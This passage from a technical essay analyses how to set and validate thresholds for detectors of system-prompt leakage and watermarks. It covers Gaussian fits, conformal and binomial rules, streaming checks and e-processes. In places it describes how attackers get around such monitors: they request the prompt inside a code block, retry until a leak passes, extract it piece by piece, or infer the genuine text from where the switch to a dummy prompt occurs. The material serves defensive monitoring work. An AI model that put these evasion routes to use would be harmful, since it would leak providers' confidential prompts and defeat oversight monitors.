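If the scores are Gaussian, the provider can correct the average false-alarm rate by replacing $z_\alpha$ with the matching Student's t value multiplied by √(1 + 1/m). For 20 responses and α = 0.001, this raises the multiplier from 3.09 to 3.67. In the base example, the threshold then rises from −0.127 to about +0.02, which is above the ceiling, so 20 responses are too few for a working detector at that rate.

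The calculation also assumes that the calibration responses are independent. If all twenty are items from one numbered list, s will tend to be too small, and the true rates will be worse than those in the table.

Membership inference has the same difficulty, but with trained models instead of calibration responses. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack deteriorated quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, or 32 per Gaussian. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports a more extreme case, in which the direct Gaussian version of its attack had trouble estimating the parameters from only four models.

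Carlini and colleagues got much better results from small samples by estimating a separate mean for each example but a single variance for all of them. With as few as 16 shadow models, this came close to their best attack. With 1,024 models, it was slightly worse than using separate variances, catching 7.9% of training examples instead of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A company that protects hundreds of similar system prompts could try the same method. It would be a poor choice if one prompt produced one-line answers and another produced essays, because their true variances would differ.

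### What a million tests of watermarks found

The best large-scale evidence about Gaussian tails in text detection comes from watermark detection. A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical trace in its text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and the model favors tokens from that part. The detector recomputes these selections and counts how many tokens fall in them. In ordinary text, about a quarter of tokens should do so by chance, and early detectors used a Gaussian to decide how far above a quarter the share had to be to count as suspicious. The null is text without a watermark, so α limits the rate of false accusations, just as it limits the rate of false alarms under a benign null.

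Until 2023, researchers had checked these false-accusation rates on only about 500 texts at a time. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens with each of ten secret keys, for a million results per setting. The actual rates were much higher than the Gaussian approximation predicted.

Part of the gap between the promised and actual false-alarm rates came from using a Gaussian to approximate the count, which follows a binomial distribution if tokens are independent. For 256 tokens, each with a one-quarter chance of being counted, a Gaussian cut-off meant to allow one false accusation in a million allows about 3.5. Fernandez and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian with the exact distribution, which narrowed the gap, especially at low rates.

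Repetition accounted for most of the remaining gap between the realised and theoretical false-alarm rates. When the same few tokens recur, the key makes the same selection each time, so the detector counts one coincidence repeatedly. An ordinary Wikipedia article about a genus of insects, full of repeated formatting, got a p-value of $10^{-21}$. When the detector counted each repeated sequence only once, the two rates matched in nearly every setting.

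*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the Gaussian test understated false positives until repeats were excluded. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the Gaussian test wrongly flagged 11.2%, 6.8% and 2.4% of 500 texts at three settings, always above its theoretical rate.

Dropping the Gaussian approximation doesn't guarantee the promised rate if the replacement still assumes independence. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a theoretical upper bound that assumes independent tokens but not a Gaussian distribution. On human text, the measured false-positive rate exceeded the bound in seven of eight settings, and by more at stricter thresholds. The study had 6,791 texts, so a single false positive already meant a rate of about 0.015%.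 That was enough to check targets of 1% or 0.1%, but it provided almost no evidence about the much lower rates that the theory also predicts.

These results apply only partly to leak detectors. A watermark detector derives its standard deviation from theory, so dependence between tokens makes that figure too small. A provider that fits a Gaussian to M measures the spread across whole responses, which already includes the effect of any dependence. Repetition is still a problem, because a response with fifty near-identical table rows contains much less independent evidence than one with fifty distinct rows, and M may be far from Gaussian for such responses. They would appear in the tail, as the insect article did.

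### Which way each error pushes

The effect of an error depends on the null, and sometimes reverses when the null changes. AdaDetectGPT's theory assumes that the model samples with the same probabilities that the detector uses for scoring, which isn't true if, for example, the model samples at a lower temperature. Zhou and colleagues found that in such settings the distribution of machine-text scores kept roughly the same shape but moved upward, so the detector missed less machine text than α allowed. With a leak null, this shift would likewise reduce missed leaks, because leaks would move further above the cut-off. With a benign null, it pushes ordinary answers over the cut-off and raises the false-alarm rate above α.

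| Departure from the fit | Benign null: α limits false alarms | Leak null: α limits missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Null scores have a long tail toward low values | Limit holds, but the detector misses more leaks than necessary | More missed leaks than α |
| A few benign responses score near zero | More false alarms than α at strict settings | Limit holds, but false alarms exceed the forecast |
| Some leaks score far below the calibration leaks | Limit holds, but missed leaks exceed the forecast | More missed leaks than α |
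| Responses are shorter than in calibration | More false alarms than α | More missed leaks than α |
| Responses are longer than in calibration | Limit holds, but the cut-off is stricter than necessary | Limit holds, but with more false alarms than necessary |
| The model samples at a lower temperature than in calibration | More false alarms than α | Limit holds, but with more false alarms |
| The calibration set is small | More false alarms than α on average | More missed leaks than α on average |

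At PromptKeeper's default of α = 0.05, the ceiling and a calibration set of twenty each add only one or two percentage points to the missed-leak rate in these examples. Calibrating on the wrong kind of leak can raise it much more. In the earlier example, about 80% of summaries went undetected. At α = 0.05, a provider should therefore check which kinds of leak it has sampled before it worries about the Gaussian approximation. At α = 0.001, the approximation becomes a serious problem because the threshold depends on a part of the curve where a few hundred calibration responses will usually provide no data.

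## Can the threshold be set without assuming a Gaussian?

A provider can set the threshold without assuming a Gaussian by scoring a set of benign responses, sorting the scores, and putting the threshold at one of the highest. This needs no formula for the distribution of M, so the ceiling at zero or a mixture of code and prose no longer breaks the limit on false alarms. But it takes more responses than a Gaussian fit, and the benign responses that the detector later checks must resemble the ones the provider scored.

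### Counting down from the highest score

Suppose a provider wants at most 10% false alarms and has scored 20 benign responses written with the system prompt in place. The three highest values of M are −0.43, −0.55 and −0.62, and the detector flags any response that scores above the threshold.

A threshold of −0.62 is too low for a 10% false-alarm rate, even though only two of the 20 benign responses score above it. The 20 scores divide the line into 21 gaps, and a new benign score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Three gaps lie above −0.62, so on average the detector will flag 3/21, or 14.3%, of benign responses.

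| Threshold | Calibration responses above it | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (highest) | 0 | 4.8% | 12% |
| −0.55 (second) | 1 | 9.5% | 39% |
| −0.62 (third) | 2 | 14.3% | 68% |

The averages are over all the sets of 20 responses the provider might have drawn. With the threshold at the second-highest score, the average false-alarm rate is below 10%, but 39% of providers who follow this rule will have a rate above 10%.

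The obvious method remains unreliable even with more data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested it on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 observations from the null class, by choosing the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of those observations. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

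A promise of "at most 10% false alarms" can mean either that the false alarm rate averages at most 10% over calibration sets, or that it is at most 10% with high probability for the one set the provider has.

### A limit on the average: conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranks, gives the limit on the average. For a new response with score M and calibration scores $M_1, \dots, M_n$, the conformal p-value is

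$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : M_i \ge M\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the response if $p \le \alpha$. In the example, a response with an M of −0.50 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the detector flags it at α = 0.10. A response at −0.58 gets 3/21, or 0.143, and passes. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a benign response. It is not the probability that the response is benign.

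The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration responses and the new one would not change their joint probability. If that holds and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, whatever the shape of their distribution, so p is at most α with probability at most α.

With n calibration responses, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For n = 20 that is 0.048, so at α = 0.01 the detector would never raise an alarm. Raising an alarm at that level requires at least 99 responses.

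Ties make the rule stricter than necessary, because a response that ties with calibration scores counts as lower than all of them. This hardly affects M, but it matters a lot for detectors that ask a language model for a rating. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated three classifiers of unwanted email on 2,000 legitimate messages. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct values when asked for the probability that an email was phishing, and GPT-4o returned only 10. With a limit of 1%, the conformal rule wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and caught 87.5% of unwanted ones using Claude's scores. Using GPT-4o's scores, it flagged 0.1% and caught 56.4%, because the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit.

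Averaging three GPT-4o ratings, sampled with some randomness, gave 105 distinct values and raised the detection rate to 73.2%. Breaking ties at random, as the randomized test in the Neyman-Pearson lemma does, raised it to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number.

The same experiment compared the conformal rule with a threshold tuned on separate validation emails. With Claude's scores, the tuned threshold wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The comparison probably overstates the conformal rule's advantage. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for a 4% error rate to look like 1% by chance. More likely, the tuned threshold fell on a tied score and the classifier flagged every email with that score.

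### A limit for the set in hand

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) object in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a limit on the average false alarm rate across calibration sets offers little to someone who has only one set, because the rate with that set may exceed the limit.

The conformal rule's realised false-alarm rate depends on which benign responses are used for calibration, and it varies less as their number, n, grows. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. Its standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ times its mean. At α = 0.001, the provider would need 100,000 benign responses to reduce the standard deviation to about 10% of the mean.

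Tong, Feng and Li's binomial rule protects the unlucky provider by choosing a higher threshold. Sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest, and let $T_{(k)}$ be the k-th. Let q be the score that benign responses exceed with probability exactly α. The false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold $T_{(k)}$ is below q, and that happens only if at least k of the n scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so if the scores are independent,

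$$\Pr(\text{false-alarm rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\,\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

The provider picks a tolerance δ, say 0.05, and uses the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ. The calculation does not use the distribution of M. If the scores have ties, the sum is an upper bound.

The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score, with k = n. The sum then has one term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, and if even that exceeds δ, no calibration score will do. The smallest usable set therefore has

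$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

responses. The table compares this minimum with the one for the limit on the average.

| α (limit on false alarms) | Smallest set, limit on the average | Smallest set, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |

(Anyone who checks the paper will find two further examples swapped. The minimum is 29 for α = 0.1 with δ = 0.05, and 45 for α = 0.05 with δ = 0.1.)

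A calibration set of the minimum size makes a poor detector, though. With 59 responses, the threshold is the highest score, which a new benign response exceeds only 1.7% of the time on average, about a third of the 5% false-alarm rate the provider allows. The results below show how extra calibration responses improve the detector from the earlier worked example, with a benign mean of −0.9 and a leak mean of −0.3, at α = 0.05 and 95% confidence.

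| Calibration responses | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Typical share of leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% | 41% |
| 300 | 9th highest | 3.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 15% |
| Unlimited | Exact | 5.0% | 10% |

A provider who can run the model can easily generate more benign responses, so there is little reason to stop at 59. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. That is sensible for limiting the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets, but at α = 0.01, about 46% of sets of 1,000 would still give the conformal rule a rate above 1%, though usually only slightly.

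The binomial rule also assumes that the provider chose α before looking at the scores. A provider who wants to compare several thresholds before choosing one needs a bound that covers all of them at once. Bates and colleagues construct such bounds by enlarging the p-values. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. For hallucination detectors, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines conformal p-values from several scores and proves a high-probability limit on false alarms when the calibration set is large enough.

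A provider who prefers PromptKeeper's null hypothesis, that a response leaks, can rank the scores of *leaking* responses instead, counting up from the lowest. If the threshold is the lowest of 59 such scores, the provider can be 95% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of leaks of that kind. PromptKeeper's guarantee then no longer assumes a Gaussian, but it still depends on the kinds of leak sampled.

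### Checking a threshold that already exists

Sometimes the provider already has a threshold, perhaps from a Gaussian fit, and wants to know its false-alarm rate. It can run the detector on n fresh benign responses and count the alarms, x. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate u at which x or fewer alarms would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{r=0}^{x}\binom{n}{r}u^r(1-u)^{n-r} = \delta .$$

If none of $n$ responses raises an alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, with confidence $1 - \delta$. For 300 responses and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.99%, so the sample supports a claimed rate no lower than about 1%. One alarm raises the bound to about 1.6%. With three alarms, the observed rate is 1%, but the bound is about 2.6%.

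The provider must fix the threshold, and the rest of the detector, before looking at these responses. Suppose it tries 20 detectors that each have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and their alarms are independent. The chance that at least one of them raises no alarm on 300 responses is 19%. If the provider keeps that detector and reports a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the report is wrong.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use this bound to detect a different kind of leak, in which a compromised server smuggles out data through its choice of tokens. Harmless numerical differences between machines can look similar, so they count how many of 125 benign responses trigger each of seven warning events. They want all seven bounds to hold together with 99.5% confidence, which makes each one loose, so even an event that none of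 the 125 responses triggered gets a bound of 5.6%. They note that a loose bound may delay detection but doesn't make benign responses look more suspicious.

### When calibration data are few

A Gaussian assumption lets a provider set a threshold beyond the highest score it has seen, which ranking can't do. For 95% confidence, the provider uses the threshold $\bar M + \kappa s$, where $\bar M$ and s are the sample mean and standard deviation, and κ is larger than the usual Gaussian multiplier to allow for error in both estimates. For α = 0.05, κ is 2.40 with 20 responses and 1.93 with 100, compared with 1.645 if the mean and standard deviation were known. In the worked example, 20 responses would typically put the threshold at −0.30, where the detector misses half of the leaks, but the rank rule can't set a threshold at all with so few. With 59 responses, the Gaussian threshold typically misses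 27% of leaks and the rank threshold 41%.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, compared the rank rule with the Gaussian rule on gene data from 118 breast cancer patients. They wanted to limit the rate of classifying positive patients as negative to α, and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it. Splitting the data left 25 positive patients for setting the threshold, too few for the rank rule at any tested α of 0.08 or below. The Gaussian rule could be used at every tested α. At α = 0.09, where both could be used, the rank rule misclassified fewer negative patients (44.8% against 53.6%), but it exceeded the limit in 11.1% of the trials, compared with 1.5% for the Gaussian rule.

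In their simulations, too, the rank rule overtook the Gaussian rule as the samples grew, even though the data were Gaussian. They recommend the rank rule whenever the sample is large enough and the score depends on more than a few features. Their Gaussian threshold was too cautious because it had to allow for errors in estimating the covariances among many features. That reason doesn't apply to M, which is a single number with one mean and one variance.

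The reason to rank M is that its distribution may not be Gaussian. In the mixture from the previous section, 2% of benign responses repeat text that the user pasted in. At α = 0.01, a Gaussian threshold estimated from 100 responses and corrected for 95% confidence would typically be at −0.23 and flag about 2.1% of benign responses. The correction covers errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation, but not in the assumed shape of the distribution.

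With 299 responses, the rank rule's false-alarm guarantee still holds on the same traffic, but the detector would miss most leaks. About six of the 299 responses would be repeated text, so the highest score, which sets the threshold, would typically be near −0.04. A detector with that threshold would miss about 96% of leaks. With traffic like this, the provider needs to handle repeated text separately, whichever rule it uses.

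### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of response

Ranking doesn't even out false alarms between prose and code in the earlier mixture. An exact 5% threshold, at −0.40, still flags a quarter of the code and almost none of the prose. To limit false alarms in each group, the provider can sort the calibration responses by language, topic or length and set a separate threshold from each group's responses.

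In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) make the threshold for detecting machine-written text depend on the text's length. Scores in their data rose with length, so a single threshold high enough for long human texts missed short machine-written ones. They divided 5,000 human texts into length ranges of equal width and computed a conformal threshold for each. They report that this kept false positives within the limit and caught more machine-written text than a single threshold did. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) likewise replaces a global threshold for the factuality of model outputs with one that depends on features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

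Each group needs its own calibration set. Five length ranges, three languages and four topics make 60 groups, and at α = 0.01 the 95% rule requires 299 responses in each, or 17,940 in total. Even then, if each threshold had exactly a 5% chance of failing, about three of the 60 groups would be expected to exceed the limit. To be 95% confident about all 60 together, the provider needs 706 responses per group, or 42,360 in total. Rare groups require the most logging. If a group makes up 0.5% of traffic, the provider has to log about 60,000 responses to find 299 from that group. It can merge small groups, but then the limit applies only to the merged group as a whole.

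Separate thresholds also let attackers choose the format in which the detector misses more leaks. In the prose and code example, the 5% threshold is −0.75 for prose and −0.25 for code. If leaks have the same scores in both formats, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the detector misses 0.1% of those it treats as prose and 62% of those it treats as code. An attacker can get the 62% rate by asking for the system prompt inside a code block. With the single threshold, the detector would miss about 26% in either format. The provider should therefore check the missed-leak rate in the group where it is highest, since a competent attacker will target that group.

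### When the calibration set stops being typical

Every limit in this section assumes that future benign responses come from the same source as the calibration set. The binomial rule and the Clopper-Pearson bound also assume that the responses are independent. If the provider takes 300 responses from only 30 conversations, the formulas will overstate how confident the provider can be.

A change in the traffic can raise the false-alarm rate above α by at most ε, the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Bista and colleagues state this bound for the conformal rule. It is useful only when α is large. If 1% of benign traffic is new and all of it scores near zero, a nominal rate of 0.1% can become 1.1%.

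Their email experiment shows a milder case. They calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on legitimate emails from another, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. A fine-tuned classifier calibrated on emails from the company Enron wrongly flagged 2.1% of those from a public spam-filter collection. GPT-4o's scores gave no false alarms in that test, but a rate of 1.7% when the two collections were swapped.

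A provider also has to recalibrate after changing the model, the system prompt or the sampling temperature. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the new scorer, collecting fresh legitimate examples and recomputing the ranks before deployment. For M, the model that computes the score also writes the text, so rescoring old responses isn't enough. The provider should keep a set of ordinary queries and have the new configuration answer them. At 300 tokens each, 2,995 answers come to about 900,000 tokens, which is modest for a monthly update.

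Replaying old queries doesn't help when the users change, but the provider can weight the calibration responses if it knows how the mix has shifted. If French rises from 5% to 20% of traffic, each French response counts four times and each of the others about 0.84 times. A set of 1,000 responses weighted this way is about as precise as 680 equally weighted ones, and the simple binomial calculation no longer applies. Weighting also can't represent users who now write in Swahili if nobody in the calibration set did.

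Leaks left in the benign set, as in the earlier example of an uncleaned log, make the threshold too high. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, give an example with two Gaussian classes whose means are two standard deviations apart. If 15% of the supposed null sample belongs to the other class, a threshold that flags 5% of the sample has a true false-alarm rate of only 0.6%. It misses 70% of the other class, compared with 36% if the sample were clean. They derive a lower threshold for users who know a minimum for the share of mislabelled items. Even an unbiased estimate of that share can't replace the minimum, because it will sometimes be too high and lower the threshold too far.

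Removing too many responses from the log sets the threshold too low. If a provider tries to remove leaks by discarding the responses with the highest M, it also discards benign ones. Suppose it discards the top 2% of benign responses this way, then sets the threshold to flag 1% of the rest. In use, the detector will flag that 1% as well as benign responses like the ones discarded, for a false-alarm rate of about 3%. To avoid this, reviewers should identify leaks by comparing suspicious responses with the system prompt, without considering the score.

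A provider can avoid benign calibration if it creates the randomness itself. Cai, Li and Zhang (2025), in *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection*, test whether one company trained its model on another's watermarked output. If it didn't, its model's tokens are independent of the secret watermark keys, so the test score has a known distribution and there is no need to sample models that weren't trained on that output. The random marker in a system prompt, described earlier, works on the same principle. Its false-alarm rate follows from how the provider drew the marker, so new users and model updates don't change it.

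## Does the limit survive repeated checking?

A significance level limits the error rate of a single check, but a service makes many. It may check a response several times while streaming it, that is, showing the text to the user as the model writes it. A conversation can add dozens of checks, and a month of traffic adds millions. If each check has a false-alarm rate of α and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

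$$1-(1-\alpha)^k .$$

At α = 0.05, that is 64% for 20 checks.

Repeated checking matters little if the provider only regenerates the flagged response, because the per-response false alarm rate already measures that harm. But if a single alarm suspends the account, the same detector suspends 64% of benign users within 20 responses. No practical α would keep a service with 30 million benign responses a month free of false alarms, so the provider has to decide whether the limit applies to a response, a conversation or an account.

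### Checks that share data

The 64% chance of at least one false alarm assumes that the 20 checks are independent. If all 20 always agreed, the chance would stay at 5%. For k checks, each with a false alarm rate of α, the chance can't exceed k times α, however the checks depend on each other.

Checks on a streamed response fall in between, because each one covers the text that earlier checks covered plus a little more. Medical researchers have the same problem when they repeatedly test a trial's results as patients' data come in. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives the error rates for equally spaced tests of accumulating data, which are shown in the last column below.

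| Number of checks, each at 5% | Independent checks | Looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 53.0% |

Dependence between checks slows the growth of the false alarm rate but doesn't stop it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of checks. It works under any dependence but is stricter than necessary when the checks overlap. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a table that McPherson published for doctors. Ten uncorrected checks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Using a level of 1.07% per check brings it back to 5%, while Bonferroni would use 0.5%. Setting the milder level requires knowing how the checks depend on each other and how many there will be.

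Dividing α across repeated checks can make a leak detector miss most leaks. In the worked example, M averages −0.9 for benign responses and −0.3 for leaks. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a 20-response conversation to 5%, the provider would have to run each check at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The cut-off would rise from −0.489 to −0.198, and the detector would miss 75% of leaking responses instead of 10%.

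### Streaming with a leak null

Jiang and colleagues say that PromptKeeper supports streaming by repeatedly testing the partial response "under a slightly stricter significance level". When a test first detects a leak, the model continues from that point under the dummy prompt. They say this preserves the guarantee, but they give no formula for the stricter level and report no streaming experiment.

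The guarantee does survive, and it doesn't need a stricter level. PromptKeeper's null is that the response leaks, so α limits missed leaks. A leaking response gets through only if it passes every check, including the one on the complete text. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{leak passes every check}) \le \Pr(\text{leak passes the final check}) \le \alpha .$$

Extra checks can only lower the missed-leak rate, even if the checks on partial responses are badly calibrated. They may be, because Jiang and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to complete responses.

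The false-alarm rate rises instead, and nothing limits it. Suppose responses have 100 tokens and token scores are independent, with standard deviations of 2.5 for benign text and 1.5 for leaks. These assumptions give the example's figures for complete responses. If every check uses the same cut-off, the share of benign responses that raise at least one alarm is as follows.

| When the detector checks | Leak null, cut-off −0.547 | Benign null, cut-off −0.489 |
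|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 8% | 5% |
| Every 25 tokens | 32% | 27% |
| Every 10 tokens | 50% | 45% |

(Independent tokens are an extreme case, and the Gaussian is crude for a ten-token text. If some responses are predictable throughout and others aren't, the rates rise less steeply.)

A stricter level makes this worse. Under a leak null, lowering α from 5% to 1% moves the cut-off down to −0.649, and checking every 25 tokens then causes false alarms on 43% of benign responses. In this example, the provider could instead raise the cut-off to −0.48, because four checks at the original cut-off miss only 2% of leaks. At −0.48, the final check alone would miss 11% of leaks, but the four checks together would still miss only 5%, and false alarms would fall from 32% to 26%. But to do this safely, the provider would have to know how the openings of leaking responses score, which PromptKeeper's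 calibration doesn't measure.

With streaming, the missed-leak rate also understates how often users see leaked text. Suppose the service holds back each block of 25 tokens until the text so far has passed its check. About 21% of leaks pass the first check, so the user sees their first 25 tokens, even though only 2% pass all four. A leak caught at the second check counts as detected, but 25 tokens are enough to disclose a password. If the service doesn't hold text back, the user sees those tokens in every leak. Switching to the dummy prompt keeps the rest of the secret out of the response but can't remove what the user has already seen. The switch may even help an attacker, because if a recitation of instructions suddenly changes subject, the part before the change was probably genuine.

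Jiang and colleagues justify repeated testing by noting that a response contains more information as it grows. But M is an average, so it can hide a late leak. If 200 ordinary tokens with a mean of −0.9 precede 50 copied tokens with a mean of −0.12, the complete response has an M of −0.74 and passes. Checking only the latest 50 tokens would catch the leak. However, checks on separate stretches of text share less data than checks on a growing text, so their false alarms add up faster.

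The inequality also doesn't cover repeated *attempts*. An attacker who fails can ask again, and each new leaking response is another chance to pass. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Limiting that probability to 5% requires a level of 0.25% per response, which lowers the cut-off to −0.721. The detector would then flag 24% of benign responses, even if it checked each one only once, and the 5% limit would still cover only 20 attempts.

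### Streaming with a benign null

With a benign null, extra checks catch more leaks but push the false alarm rate above its limit. In the table, checking every 25 tokens raises the rate from a nominal 5% to 27%. Most of the increase comes from the first check, because M varies so much over 25 tokens. A cut-off adjusted for length would help, but repeated checks would still add false alarms.

The provider can calibrate all the checks together. It runs complete benign responses through the full schedule of checks, records each response's highest score, and applies the earlier rank rule to these maxima. With 59 responses, setting the threshold at the largest maximum gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of benign responses will trigger an alarm at any point during streaming. The provider doesn't have to work out how the checks depend on each other or divide α among them, because the maxima already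 reflect that dependence.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026) tested this idea on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. They defined a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence and calibrated a single threshold on complete sequences. In the mathematics test, a separate model estimated after each step whether the solution was still correct. The single threshold did about as well as more elaborate sequential tests and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution.

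With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used the separate model, but only around half when they used the writing model's own token log-probabilities. That result concerns mistakes, which need not affect log-probabilities the way copying does. Schirmer and colleagues also acknowledge that one fixed threshold ignores how the signal changes over time, which is a more direct concern for leak detectors. With M, the short openings would produce most of the highest scores and raise the threshold for every output. The provider should standardise M for length before taking the maximum.

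This approach works only for sequences that end. A response ends, but a provider may want to monitor an account for as long as it exists.

### Evidence that allows a check at any time

Statisticians use e-values for a stream with no fixed end. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null in a game that offers no advantage if the null is true.

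Suppose the provider flags responses with an M above −0.489, a threshold that at most 5% of benign responses exceed, and wants to know whether one account's flag rate is above 5%. The provider starts with $W_0 = 1$. After each response, it multiplies W by 4.8 if the detector flagged the response and by 0.8 if it didn't. At a flag rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.

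| Response | Flagged? | Factor | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.8 | 3.84 |
| 3 | No | 0.8 | 3.07 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 2.46 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.8 | 11.80 |
| 6 | No | 0.8 | 9.44 |
| 7 | Yes | 4.8 | 45.30 |

If the flag rate is at most 5% whatever happened before, the expected next value of W is never more than its current value. A process with this property is a supermartingale. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer stops. Ville's inequality then gives

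$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha .$$

For α = 0.05, the provider raises an alarm when W reaches 20, which happens here at the seventh response. The chance that W *ever* reaches 20 for a benign account is at most 5%, even if the provider checks after every response for years.

If we stop checking each benign stream as soon as W reaches 20, the expected value of W when we stop is at most 1, because W is an e-process. If more than 5% of benign streams reached 20, those streams alone would bring the average above 1.

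A test planned for exactly seven responses would raise an alarm at two flags, because the probability of two or more flags among seven benign responses is 4.4%. The e-process requires three flags in this run because its limit also covers every later check.

An e-process also can't react to a single leak, since one flag multiplies W by only 4.8. Two flags in a row are enough to raise an alarm at the start, but after 20 unflagged responses W is about 0.01 and five in a row are needed. Restarting W at 1 would shorten this delay, but each restart gives a benign account another chance of a false alarm. An e-process therefore can't replace the check on each response, but it could help a provider notice an account that extracts a prompt piece by piece, which PromptKeeper's separate checks don't look for.

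The limit also applies per account. Among a million benign accounts, α = 0.05 allows up to 50,000 false alarms. To allow at most 1,000 false alarms, the provider would set α to 0.001 and wait for W to reach 1,000. In the run above, W would reach that threshold after two more flags in a row.

### Watermarks, where the null is known

Watermark detection suits e-processes especially well. In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) mainly study a watermark that uses a secret key to generate a random number for every possible next token. The detector recomputes the number Y for the token that appears. Y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in text without the watermark, and tends to be higher in watermarked text. α limits false accusations, as in the earlier watermark tests.

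Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, use a particularly simple factor for each token:

$$(1-\lambda)\,(1-Y)^{-\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1 .$$

With λ = 0.5, a Y of 0.96 multiplies the evidence by 2.5, and a Y of 0.19 multiplies it by 0.56. The average factor is exactly 1 when Y is uniform. The detector can adjust λ as it goes, as long as it uses only earlier tokens. It doesn't need to store those tokens.

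Both papers compared e-processes with tests designed for a text of fixed length. When they applied the fixed-length tests after every token at a nominal 5%, the rate of false accusations soon rose far above 5%, while the e-processes stayed below it. Su and colleagues found that some fixed-length tests detected more watermarked text, as expected given their weaker guarantee. But the average of two e-processes detected roughly as much, and in some settings with a lower sampling temperature it detected more than the best fixed-length test.

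*Who Drifted* (2026) monitored a language model used to grade other models' answers. A rolling test with no correction for repeated checks raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged streams in two datasets, compared with at most 3% for the e-process. A conventional change detector also kept false alarms low, but it detected a subtle shift towards lenient grading in only 8% and 40% of streams, while the e-process detected it in 97% and 83%.

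A leak detector has no secret key that determines the null distribution, so it has to estimate how often benign responses trigger a flag. If the estimate is too low, the average factor exceeds 1 and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The sequential tests that Schirmer and colleagues used for comparison included an e-process that learned its distributions from data. It exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% when monitoring one of the two models in the mathematics test.

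### When the benign rate has to be estimated

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this by replacing the estimate with a cautious upper bound. Their monitor tests for a compromised server, but its null hypothesis is benign behaviour and its statistics would also apply to detecting prompt disclosure.

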